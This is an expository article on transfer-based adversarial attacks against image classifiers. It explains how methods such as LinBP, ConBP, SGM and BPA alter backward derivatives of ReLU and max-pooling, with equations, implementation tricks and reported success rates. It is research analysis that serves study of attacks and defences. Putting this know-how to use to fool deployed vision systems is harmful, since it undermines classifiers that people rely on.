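# Changing the backward derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling in transfer-based adversarial attacks

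## Transfer attacks and the gradient they follow

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described such images for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. Other networks, not used in the search, often misclassified the altered images too. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they made images against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a second, smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. The smaller network made no errors when the digits were altered with larger random noise instead.

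In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and submits the perturbed image to a different model, the victim. The attacker may know nothing about the victim's weights or architecture. The attack is possible because examples made on the surrogate can also fool victims, and transferability is how often they do.

Researchers have tried many ways to make attacks transfer better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred attacks and sorts them into six classes. One class, model-related attacks, changes how the surrogate computes its outputs or gradients. Some of these attacks leave the surrogate's predictions unchanged and replace only the derivatives of two very common layers, ReLU and max-pooling, as the gradient passes back from the loss to the image. The best-known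 example is the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), introduced in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Tong and He, 2023). Replacing these derivatives seems odd, since the attacker already has the correct ones.

### Budgets and success rates

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder because the victim must output a class the attacker chose beforehand. In the BPA experiments, an ordinary untargeted attack computed on one network, ResNet-50, fooled another, DenseNet, on 36.86% of images after ten optimisation steps. The targeted version succeeded on only 4.48%, even with 300 steps.

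Both kinds of attack work under a budget, usually a limit on the l-infinity norm of the perturbation. This norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these values rescaled to between 0 and 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets every colour value move by up to 8 levels in either direction, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The BPA paper uses 8/255, while the 2026 survey uses 16/255, which it describes as common practice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stayed at or below 16 levels because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they see them at all. Success rates at 8/255 and 16/255 are not comparable.

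The success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. The untargeted rate includes images that the victim would misclassify even without the perturbation, unless the experimenter removes them first. Wang, Tong and He removed them by drawing 5,000 ImageNet images that all their victims classified correctly before the attack.

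### From gradient to perturbation

Let J(x, y) be the surrogate's loss on image x with true label y. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to y, so the loss is high when that probability is low. An untargeted attack searches for the image within the budget that has the highest loss. The gradient ∇J(x, y), which has one component for each colour value in the image, gives the search direction.

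The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient and δ the perturbation, the loss then changes by the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Under an l-infinity budget, each δᵢ can independently take any value between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. Small changes can add up to a large increase because an image has many values (150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). The step is optimal for a linear model, but for a deep network it relies on an approximation that can be poor over a distance of ε.

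The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is the iterative method I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original image and within the valid pixel range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. If an attacker starts from the clean image and sets α to ε divided by the number of steps, the perturbation cannot exceed the budget, so clipping to ε is unnecessary. The BPA experiments take ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the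 limit after five steps, and clipping holds it there for the other five.

A third method, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum of past gradients and step along its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The sum starts at g₀ = 0, and the decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. The method divides each gradient by its l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components, because the gradient's scale varies a good deal from one step to the next. For a targeted attack, all of these methods replace y with the chosen class and subtract the step, which lowers the loss on that class. Any of them can serve as a base attack, the procedure that turns gradients into a perturbation, whatever the source of the gradients.

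The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so a component of 0.001 and a component of 5 move their pixels by the same amount. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that taking the sign amounts to dividing each component by its own absolute value. One measure of the distortion is the cosine similarity between the gradient and its sign, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, found an average of 0.64 over 1,000 images. If the components followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the average would be about 0.80, so real gradients probably concentrate much of their size in relatively few pixels.

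Multiplying the whole input gradient by a positive constant doesn't change the steps of FGSM, I-FGSM or PGD, because every sign stays the same. It doesn't change the steps of MI-FGSM either, because dividing by the norm cancels the constant. Any benefit from changing a derivative therefore can't come from making the gradient bigger overall. In the methods without momentum, a changed derivative can affect a given step only by flipping the sign of some pixel's component or making a zero component nonzero. MI-FGSM is a little more sensitive, because the relative sizes of the components enter the running sum before the sign is taken.

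More steps do not always help against a victim either. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with Inception v3 as surrogate and Inception v4 as victim. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%, while I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 100% and the victim on only 22.8%. MI-FGSM also scored 100% on the surrogate but reached 48.8% on the victim, so a perfect score on the surrogate does not determine the score on the victim. Dong and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of I-FGSM to overfitting, in which the attack settles into a peak of the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate.

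### What the layers do to the gradient

A network is a chain of layers. Write z₀ for the image, z₁ for the output of the first layer, and so on up to zₙ, from which the loss follows. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a product of one factor per layer:

∂J/∂x = ∂J/∂zₙ · ∂zₙ/∂zₙ₋₁ · … · ∂z₂/∂z₁ · ∂z₁/∂x

Software computes this product starting from the loss. Each layer multiplies the gradient with respect to its output by its own factor and passes the result to the layer before it. That factor is the layer's backward rule, which is normally the layer's true derivative.

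For a convolutional or fully connected layer, the factor comes from the layer's weights and is the same for every image, but for ReLU it depends on the layer's input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero in the forward pass and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its derivative is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative. (At exactly zero there is no derivative, and software conventionally uses 0.) If three units had inputs 1.5, −0.1 and −2.0, and the gradient arriving from above is 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, then the gradient passed backward is 0.4, 0 and 0. The second unit's gradient is set to zero just like the third's, even though its input was only 0.1 below zero.

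Max-pooling shrinks a feature map, the grid of activations inside a network, by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Its derivative sends the whole incoming gradient to the position that held the largest value. If a two-by-two window holds the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the incoming gradient is 0.5, the first position receives 0.5 and the other three receive zero, including the one that held 0.8. When two-by-two windows do not overlap, three quarters of the positions in the feature map receive zero. When windows overlap, a position that holds the largest value in several of them receives the sum of their gradients.

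Multiplying out the chain-rule product gives the gradient at a pixel as a sum over all paths from the loss back to that pixel, where each path contributes the product of the factors along it. If any factor is zero, the path contributes nothing. An inactive ReLU has a zero derivative, so one near the output removes every path that runs through it, however large the weights on the rest of the path.

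Wang, Tong and He call this gradient truncation and hold that it harms transferability. The zeros are correct derivatives, although the name suggests a fault. If a ReLU's input is −2.0, a tiny change to it leaves the output at zero and the loss unchanged. The calculus doesn't imply any harm to transfer, so that has to be shown by experiment.

### Backward rules that do not match the forward function

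For each operation, a deep-learning library such as PyTorch runs separate code for the forward and backward passes. A programmer can write the backward code by hand, so it need not compute the true derivative of the forward pass. The toolbox *advertorch v0.1* (2019), built on PyTorch, includes a wrapper for this. The user passes in a module and either writes its backward rule directly or names a second function whose derivative is used instead. The wrapper changes the gradient that comes back through the module but not the module's outputs.

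The toolbox provides this wrapper for backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), an attack technique named in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Several research groups had proposed protecting a classifier by first cleaning the image with a step that had no usable derivative. Gradient attacks then failed, which made the defence look strong. But a cleaning step returns nearly the same image it receives, so the attacker can run the real step on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, on the backward pass. Machine-learning researchers already used this trick in training, under the name straight-through estimator.

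BPDA generalises it to any layer whose derivative is missing or useless. The forward pass uses the real layer, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a differentiable function that approximates the layer. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference depended on some form of unusable gradient. With BPDA and two companion techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They note that the attack often needs more steps because the gradients are slightly wrong. They also found that the approximation should be used only in the backward pass, because the attack worked many times less well or failed altogether when they used it in both directions.

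BPDA is still in regular use. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, a 2025 paper on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, calls it a popular adaptive attack on such defences. Their exact gradient exists but takes a lot of time and memory to compute, so attackers commonly compute the gradient as if the cleaning process were the identity.

The derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling are available and easy to compute, and the surrogate was trained with them. But according to a footnote in the 2018 BPDA paper, one can also apply BPDA to an already differentiable network "to obtain a more useful gradient", and the transfer methods do this. Linear backpropagation (LinBP, 2020) treats the derivative of chosen ReLUs as 1 everywhere, continuous backpropagation (ConBP, 2021) uses the derivative of a smooth approximation of ReLU, and BPA changes the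 backward rules for both ReLU and max-pooling. LinBP also drops BPDA's requirement that the substitute resemble the layer, since its substitute, the identity function, differs from ReLU on all negative inputs.

If the true gradient is sound, a substitute should do worse. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used this reasoning to check for unusable gradients and found that PGD with the full gradient always beat PGD with BPDA on the attacked model. That test covered only two images, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the reasoning is sound for small steps because, to first order, no direction within the budget raises the surrogate's loss faster than the one the true gradient gives. Mądry and colleagues tested where such steps lead. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly,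 so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima.

The expectation fails badly against victim models. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) used I-FGSM to make examples on VGG-19, with the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.03. These examples fooled a wide ResNet 64.32% of the time when made with the true gradient and 91.60% of the time when made with the LinBP gradient. In the BPA experiments, PGD's success rate on DenseNet rose from 36.86% to 70.70% when the attack used BPA's altered derivatives. The budget, number of steps and surrogate were unchanged.

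Step length may explain part of this. The true gradient is the best guide only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and a full FGSM step goes well beyond that. Guo and colleagues found that with a single step of 0.03, the LinBP gradient worked better even against the surrogate itself, fooling VGG-19 on 92.50% of images, compared with 66.68% for the true gradient. With many small steps, however, both gradients fool the surrogate almost every time (99.96% and 100%), yet the large gap on the victims remains. Both gradients are computed from the surrogate alone, so it is unclear why getting its derivatives wrong in these particular ways should produce a better direction for attacking networks with different weights and often a different architecture.

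## Constant and smooth replacements for the ReLU derivative

LinBP, which treats chosen ReLUs as having a derivative of 1 everywhere, grew out of an older theory of why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many small changes add up. Researchers favour units such as ReLU because near-linear behaviour makes a network easy to train. The theory also offers an explanation for transfer. If the loss is roughly linear around an image, any large enough perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient will raise the loss, so adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space. And if networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier learned from that data, one network's gradient is a fair guide to another's.

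To check the second idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and compared its mistakes with those of two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

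### Removing ReLUs from the surrogate

If near-linearity makes adversarial examples transfer, a more linear surrogate should produce examples that transfer better. Guo and colleagues tested this with a VGG-19 that classified 93.34% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They removed every ReLU in its last two blocks from both the forward and backward passes and used the resulting network as the surrogate. This reduced the network's accuracy, so they also fine-tuned it and attacked it again after each training epoch. The table gives average success rates on three victims (a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) at a perturbation budget of 0.03. The last row shows LinBP, which does not change the forward pass.

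| Source of the gradient | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified VGG-19 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| Late ReLUs deleted, no fine-tuning | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| Late ReLUs deleted, best point in fine-tuning | 56.2% | 91.5% |
| LinBP | 57.1% | 91.2% |

Deleting the ReLUs helped the iterative attack even without fine-tuning, although it made the single-step attack worse. After one pass of fine-tuning, the altered network did better than the original with both attacks. Transfer peaked after about 80 passes, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then declined. Guo and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting. An attacker could not easily stop at the peak, because finding it requires testing on victim models.

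Guo, Li and Chen (2020) describe the linearity hypothesis as partially verified, which is fair. In a further experiment, reported in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples (Supplementary Material)*, they fine-tuned only the layers that had lost their ReLUs and froze the earlier ones. Transfer improved at first but ended below that of the unmodified VGG-19. This surrogate was as linear in its late layers as the successful one, so linearity alone cannot be enough. Guo et al. attribute the result to the surrogate's lower capacity to learn. More generally, they argue that a surrogate that predicts badly has gradients unlike those of the victims, so any benefit from the linearity gained by deleting a ReLU comes with a loss of accuracy.

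### Making only the backward pass linear

LinBP avoids that cost by keeping every ReLU in the forward pass. Write the network as alternating weight matrices and ReLUs, leaving out biases and batch normalisation, and let Mᵢ be the diagonal matrix that records which ReLUs were active after layer i, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. If the attacker changes the rule from layer k onward, the true gradient is

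∂J/∂x = ∂J/∂zₙ · Wₙ Mₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … Mₖ Wₖ · ∂zₖ₋₁/∂x

and the LinBP gradient is

∂J/∂zₙ · Wₙ Wₙ₋₁ … Wₖ · ∂zₖ₋₁/∂x

The only difference is that LinBP omits the matrices M. The first factor still depends on the intact network's prediction for the image, and the last factor still contains the true ReLU derivatives of the early layers. Between them, the gradient passes through a product of weights that is the same for every image, except for the effect of any max-pooling layers, which LinBP does not change.

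As the table shows, this matched the best fine-tuned surrogate without any training. Guo and colleagues see it as a better compromise between linearity and accuracy. They found that success varied with k, the position at which the linear part begins. In their main experiments they changed the last two blocks of VGG-19 and the last eight residual blocks of ResNet-50.

### Residual blocks and re-normalisation

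ResNet-50 needs a correction that VGG-19 does not. A residual block adds the output of a small branch of layers to the block's own input, which travels past the branch along a skip connection:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + Wᵢ₊₁ σ(Wᵢ zᵢ)

Here σ is ReLU. The true derivative of the block is 1 + Wᵢ₊₁ Mᵢ Wᵢ, where the 1 (strictly, an identity matrix) comes from the skip connection and the second term from the branch. Removing Mᵢ gives 1 + Wᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ. Few units are active in late layers, so removing Mᵢ can make the branch term much larger, while the skip term stays at 1.

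The effect compounds from block to block. Suppose the signal is a single number and each branch has eight hidden units, each of which adds 0.1 to the derivative when it is active. With two active units, the true derivative of a block is 1.2, and removing the mask raises it to 1.8. Over eight blocks, the true derivative is 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. The path that uses only skip connections contributes 1 to this total, or 23%. Without the masks, the total is about 110, and the same path contributes less than 1%.

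This is unwelcome because gradient that comes through skip connections seems to transfer especially well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, first noticed this on a ResNet-18 surrogate. When they let the gradient bypass the last two branches, the success rate on a VGG-19 victim rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. Their Skip Gradient Method (SGM) is a milder version. It multiplies the gradient by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, whenever it passes through a branch, so the derivative of a block becomes 1 + γ · ∂f/∂z, where f is the branch. With γ = 0.5, the gradient along a path through three branches is scaled by 1/8, while the gradient along skip connections alone is unchanged. In ten-step PGD attacks on Inception v3 at a budget of 16/255, SGM raised the success rate from 22.80% to 36.71% with ResNet-50 as surrogate, and from 36.01% to 65.48% with DenseNet-201.

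Guo and colleagues took the lesson from SGM and rescaled the linear branch so that it would not drown out the skip connection. They multiply it by a factor αᵢ, chosen so that the branch term has the same norm as it has in the true derivative:

αᵢ ‖Wᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ‖ = ‖Wᵢ₊₁ Mᵢ Wᵢ‖, so αᵢ = ‖Wᵢ₊₁ Mᵢ Wᵢ‖ / ‖Wᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ‖

The block's backward rule is then 1 + αᵢ Wᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ. If every unit in the branch is active, αᵢ is 1 and nothing changes. In the example with eight hidden units, αᵢ is 0.25, which brings the derivative back to exactly 1.2. Re-normalisation cancels the effect of LinBP here because the example is one-dimensional. In a real branch, which has many dimensions, it restores only the overall size of the term. Re-normalised LinBP therefore still changes the direction of the branch's gradient, unlike SGM, which just shrinks it.

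The two can therefore be combined by multiplying the branch term by both αᵢ and a decay factor. Most of the gain comes from LinBP, though. Guo and colleagues attacked five ImageNet victim models with ResNet-50 as surrogate, a budget of 0.05 and 300 steps, using 5,000 images that all the victims classified correctly. I-FGSM with the true gradient had an average success rate of 38.6%. SGM, with its decay factor tuned for the best result, raised this to 52.1%, and LinBP alone raised it to 75.5%. Combining the two gave 78.9%.

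Nearly all of LinBP's gain came after the first step. A single FGSM step reached 39.5% with LinBP and 36.1% with the true gradient. With the true gradient, the other 299 steps added almost nothing against the victims. Guo and colleagues report that LinBP also helped stronger base attacks, raising the average for a version of PGD that adds fresh noise at every step from 50.0% to 82.3%.

Targeted attacks remained very hard. At 16/255, LinBP raised the average success rate from 0.23% to 6.74% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but only from 0.14% to 0.33% with Inception v3.

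The intermediate level attack (ILA) starts from an existing adversarial example, measures how that example changed the activations of one middle layer, and pushes them as far as possible in the same direction. It averaged 67.8% in the ResNet-50 experiment, well ahead of SGM. Guo and colleagues point out that ILA's objective is more linear than the usual loss, since it ignores the later layers and replaces the loss with a simple projection, and suggest that this may partly explain why it works. LinBP did not always beat ILA. With Inception v3 as surrogate and a budget of 4/255, ILA averaged 23.0%, LinBP 19.9% and plain PGD 12.1%.

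### A smooth rule in place of a constant

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that LinBP works but doubted that linearity was the reason. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a unit starts passing gradient when its input changes only slightly, from −0.01 to 0.01. They conjectured that this jump makes the gradient unstable and harms transfer. If so, LinBP would help because its constant derivative has no jump, even if linearity itself were irrelevant.

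Their test was a rule that is continuous without being constant. ConBP uses ReLU in the forward pass and the derivative of parametric softplus in the backward pass. Softplus is a smooth curve that resembles ReLU with its corner rounded off, and a parameter β sets how tight the corner is:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

Differentiating cancels the 1/β and gives exp(βz) / (1 + exp(βz)), which is the sigmoid of βz. As β grows without limit, the sigmoid approaches the derivative of ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches one half for every input.

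Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the rule rises only from 0.27 at an input of −2 to 0.73 at an input of 2. In the earlier example of three units with inputs 1.5, −0.1 and −2.0, ReLU's true derivative turned an incoming gradient of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3 into 0.4, 0 and 0. LinBP passes back all three values unchanged. ConBP passes back about 0.27, −0.10 and 0.08, so inactive units still contribute, but the rule scales their gradients down more as their inputs become more negative.

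The first comparison of the two rules used an ImageNet-trained VGG-19, which has no skip connections and so needs no re-normalisation. It changed the derivatives of between 1 and 15 ReLUs in the later part of the network and averaged the success rate over six victim models. I-FGSM with the true gradient reached 37.7%.

| ReLUs changed | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.6% |
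| 5 | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 46.1% |
| 13 | 17.8% | 49.8% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.6% |

LinBP does best with three changed ReLUs, and its performance drops sharply somewhere between seven and nine. With 15, it does far worse than making no change, and it fails on a third of the images even against the surrogate itself, where ConBP still succeeds every time. LinBP's formula helps explain the drop: the matrices M carry most of the information about how the network responds to a particular image, so an attack that removes nearly all of them follows a gradient that has little to do with that image. ConBP keeps a smoothed version of the information about which units were active, and its results mostly improve as it is applied to more of the network.

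Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on ResNet-50, with and without re-normalisation. The table shows average success rates on five victim models at a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Method | Without re-normalisation | With re-normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, true gradient | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| LinBP | 45.8% | 73.4% |
| ConBP | 75.2% | 82.4% |

Most of LinBP's gain here comes from re-normalisation. Without it, LinBP is only 7.6 points better than the true gradient, and at the smaller budget of 0.03 it is no better (31.0% against 32.0%). ConBP depends on re-normalisation much less, probably because its rule already shrinks the gradient from the residual branch. Near an input of zero, the rule gives a derivative of about one half, and each branch of ResNet-50 contains two ReLUs, so the branch gradient is roughly a quarter of what LinBP would give. This resembles the decay factor in SGM.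 The comparison without re-normalisation therefore mixes the effect of a smooth rule with the effect of a smaller branch gradient, and the 9-point gap that remains with re-normalisation is the fairer estimate of what smoothness adds.

Even that gap is uncertain, because the experiment appears to have been small. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many images they used, but every success rate they give for a single victim is a whole percentage, even though they print two decimal places. The one exception is a row for ILA at a budget of 0.1, which matches the figures of Guo and colleagues to the second decimal. With 5,000 images, only about one score in fifty would be a whole percentage, so the most likely explanation is a test set of 100. A success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points on 100 images, compared with ±1.4 points on 5,000. Averaging over victims narrows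 the margin somewhat, but less than it would if each victim had been tested on different images.

Small differences in these results therefore mean little, including LinBP's lead at three changed ReLUs and ConBP's at five and seven. The 37-point gap at 15 ReLUs is far too large to be chance. On ResNet-50, with re-normalisation at 0.05, ConBP beat LinBP on four of the five victims and tied on the fifth, so it is probably better there, though the true advantage could easily be half or twice what the table shows. The results are also close to the larger study's at this budget (73.4% for LinBP against 75.5%), but less so at 0.03, where I-FGSM with the true gradient averages 32.0% in one paper and 22.2% in the other. Sampling error would rarely produce a difference that big, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

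### Is it linearity or continuity?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a continuous derivative is sufficient for better transfer and that LinBP's success shouldn't count as evidence for the linearity hypothesis. Their experiment supports part of this. If transfer improved only because the backward pass became more linear, LinBP should beat ConBP and keep improving as it replaced more ReLUs. On VGG-19, neither happened once many layers were changed. However, Guo and colleagues had already warned that removing more ReLUs from a surrogate can be counterproductive, and they never claimed that more linearity is always better. A collapse at nine or more layers is compatible with the compromise they described.

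The positive half of the conclusion is harder to accept because of a result in the same table. LinBP's derivative is constant, and therefore continuous, but with 15 ReLUs changed it scored less than half as well as ReLU's discontinuous derivative. So continuity can't be sufficient, at least not at every depth.

As β approaches 0, the softplus derivative approaches one half everywhere. On a plain chain of layers such as VGG-19, a derivative of one half everywhere gives the same attack as a derivative of 1 everywhere, because the constant factor drops out when the attacker takes the sign. ConBP with a very small β would therefore behave like LinBP and score about 17.5% with 15 ReLUs changed. With a very large β, it would behave like the true gradient and score about 37.7%. The rule is continuous for every β in between, but only some of those values can give the improvement to 54.6%, so continuity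 alone does not explain it. The improvement seems to depend on how much gradient the rule lets through inactive units and how much it still distinguishes them from active ones. β = 0.5 balances the two better than either extreme.

The experiment also doesn't show that continuity is necessary. LinBP and ConBP both remove the jump at zero, but they also pass gradient through units with negative inputs, which ReLU's derivative never does. Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule that would separate these two changes, such as a derivative of 1 for positive inputs and 0.3 for negative ones, which keeps a jump while letting some gradient through. If attacks using that rule transferred as well as those using ConBP, the zero derivative for negative inputs would be a more likely cause of poor transfer than the jump.

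LinBP and ConBP change only the backward pass, so they don't directly test the wider linearity hypothesis, which concerns how networks respond to real changes in the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. They found that images and their FGSM counterparts lie in different regions, and that moving in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than moving in a random direction. They conclude that the linear explanation is false. Their result rules out the strict version, in which both images share a region. But the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one, and a function with many small changes in slope could still be close to linear overall.

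A year after ConBP, *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (2022) still cited the finding that more linear backpropagation helps transfer as recent support for the linearity hypothesis.

### Smoothing the forward pass as well

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022) offers a third explanation for the benefit of a smoother surrogate. It starts from the observation that some images already fool several models when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer unusually well. It proposes that such images lie where real data are sparse, so no model has learned to handle them properly. A perturbation that moves an ordinary image into such a region should then fool many models.

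One can estimate the direction in which the density of real images of the correct class decreases, then measure how closely the surrogate's gradient matches it. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) describes this measure and explains that the direction depends on the data rather than on any one network, so an attack that follows it should work on networks in general.

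The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack changes the surrogate to increase this agreement. According to Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey, it replaces ReLU with softplus and multiplies the output of each residual branch by a factor λ, then sets β and λ by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting. ConBP and SGM use similar components, but here the forward pass also uses softplus, so the gradient is the true derivative of a slightly different network.

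Using softplus in the forward pass limits how smooth the function can be. Softplus lies above ReLU everywhere, and the difference is largest at zero, where it equals ln 2 divided by β. At ConBP's setting of β = 0.5, a unit with an input of zero would output 1.39 instead of 0, and the weights, which were trained for ReLU, would receive badly distorted inputs. ConBP can use such a low β because it keeps ReLU in the forward pass. The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack needs a β that smooths the gradient without spoiling the predictions, unless the attacker retrains the network.

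In the survey's common test, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averaged 48.1% across both ordinary and defended models, compared with 46.6% for LinBP and 46.5% for SGM. The attack changes both the activation and the branch, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

The same substitution is also useful in defence. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar approach in concurrent work on adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it resists them. A better gradient would give the network harder examples to learn from, whether or not those examples would fool other networks.

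## The SiLU derivative as a non-monotonic rule for ReLU

Like ConBP, BPA keeps ReLU in the forward pass and uses a smooth curve as its backward rule, but BPA's curve drops below zero for some inputs. Wang and colleagues took the curve from SiLU, the sigmoid-weighted linear unit, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input:

SiLU(z) = z · s(z), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For large positive inputs, the sigmoid is close to 1 and SiLU returns almost exactly z. For large negative inputs, it returns almost zero, so SiLU is close to ReLU when the input is far from zero. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed SiLU in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* as an activation function for agents that learn to play Tetris and Atari games.

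By the product rule, the derivative of z · s(z) is s(z) + z · s′(z). The sigmoid's own derivative is s(z)(1 − s(z)), so

SiLU′(z) = s(z) + z · s(z)(1 − s(z)) = s(z) · (1 + z(1 − s(z)))

This is the factor by which BPA multiplies the gradient at each ReLU it changes. A programmer can get it without writing any backward code, using a trick described in *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025), a paper on training networks with substitute derivatives:

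y = SiLU(z) − stop(SiLU(z)) + stop(ReLU(z))

Here "stop" returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant in the backward pass. The first two terms cancel, so y equals ReLU(z). Only the first term is differentiated, so the gradient is that of SiLU.

The table compares the rule with ReLU's true derivative and with ConBP's rule at β = 0.5.

| Input z | True derivative | ConBP | SiLU rule |
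|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| −2.4 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| −1.28 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

The SiLU rule is much steeper around zero than ConBP's. A unit with an input of −1.28 passes back 35% of its gradient under ConBP and none under the SiLU rule. The SiLU rule's values at z and −z add up to 1, so it has a peak of 1.10 at 2.4 and a low of −0.10 at −2.4.

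### Gradients with the wrong sign

The SiLU rule is non-monotonic, meaning that it both rises and falls. As the input increases from far below zero, the rule first falls from 0 to −0.10, then rises to 1.10, then falls back towards 1. The term is slightly confusing because SiLU itself is also non-monotonic. It has what *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) calls a "bump" below zero, and Elfwing and colleagues give its minimum as about −0.28, at an input of about −1.28.

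In a network that uses SiLU, a negative derivative is correct because raising a unit's input from −2.4 to −2.3 slightly lowers its output. A ReLU's output stays at zero over the same interval. But under BPA, a strongly inactive ReLU passes back up to a tenth of the incoming gradient with its sign reversed, so the attacker computes a gradient as if raising that unit's input would lower its output.

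The effect is small along any one path. If a path runs through two consecutive units with negative derivatives, the signs cancel and the product is at most 0.01. How often the derivative is negative depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs were standard normal, about 10% would fall below −1.28, but batch normalisation's learned scale and shift can make this share much larger or smaller.

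Wang and colleagues argue that a good rule should ignore extreme inputs and reflect the magnitude of the rest. They point out that the SiLU rule varies mainly for inputs between −5 and 5 and closely resembles ReLU's derivative outside that range. They credit its smoothness and non-monotonicity with giving "more accurate and reliable gradient information".

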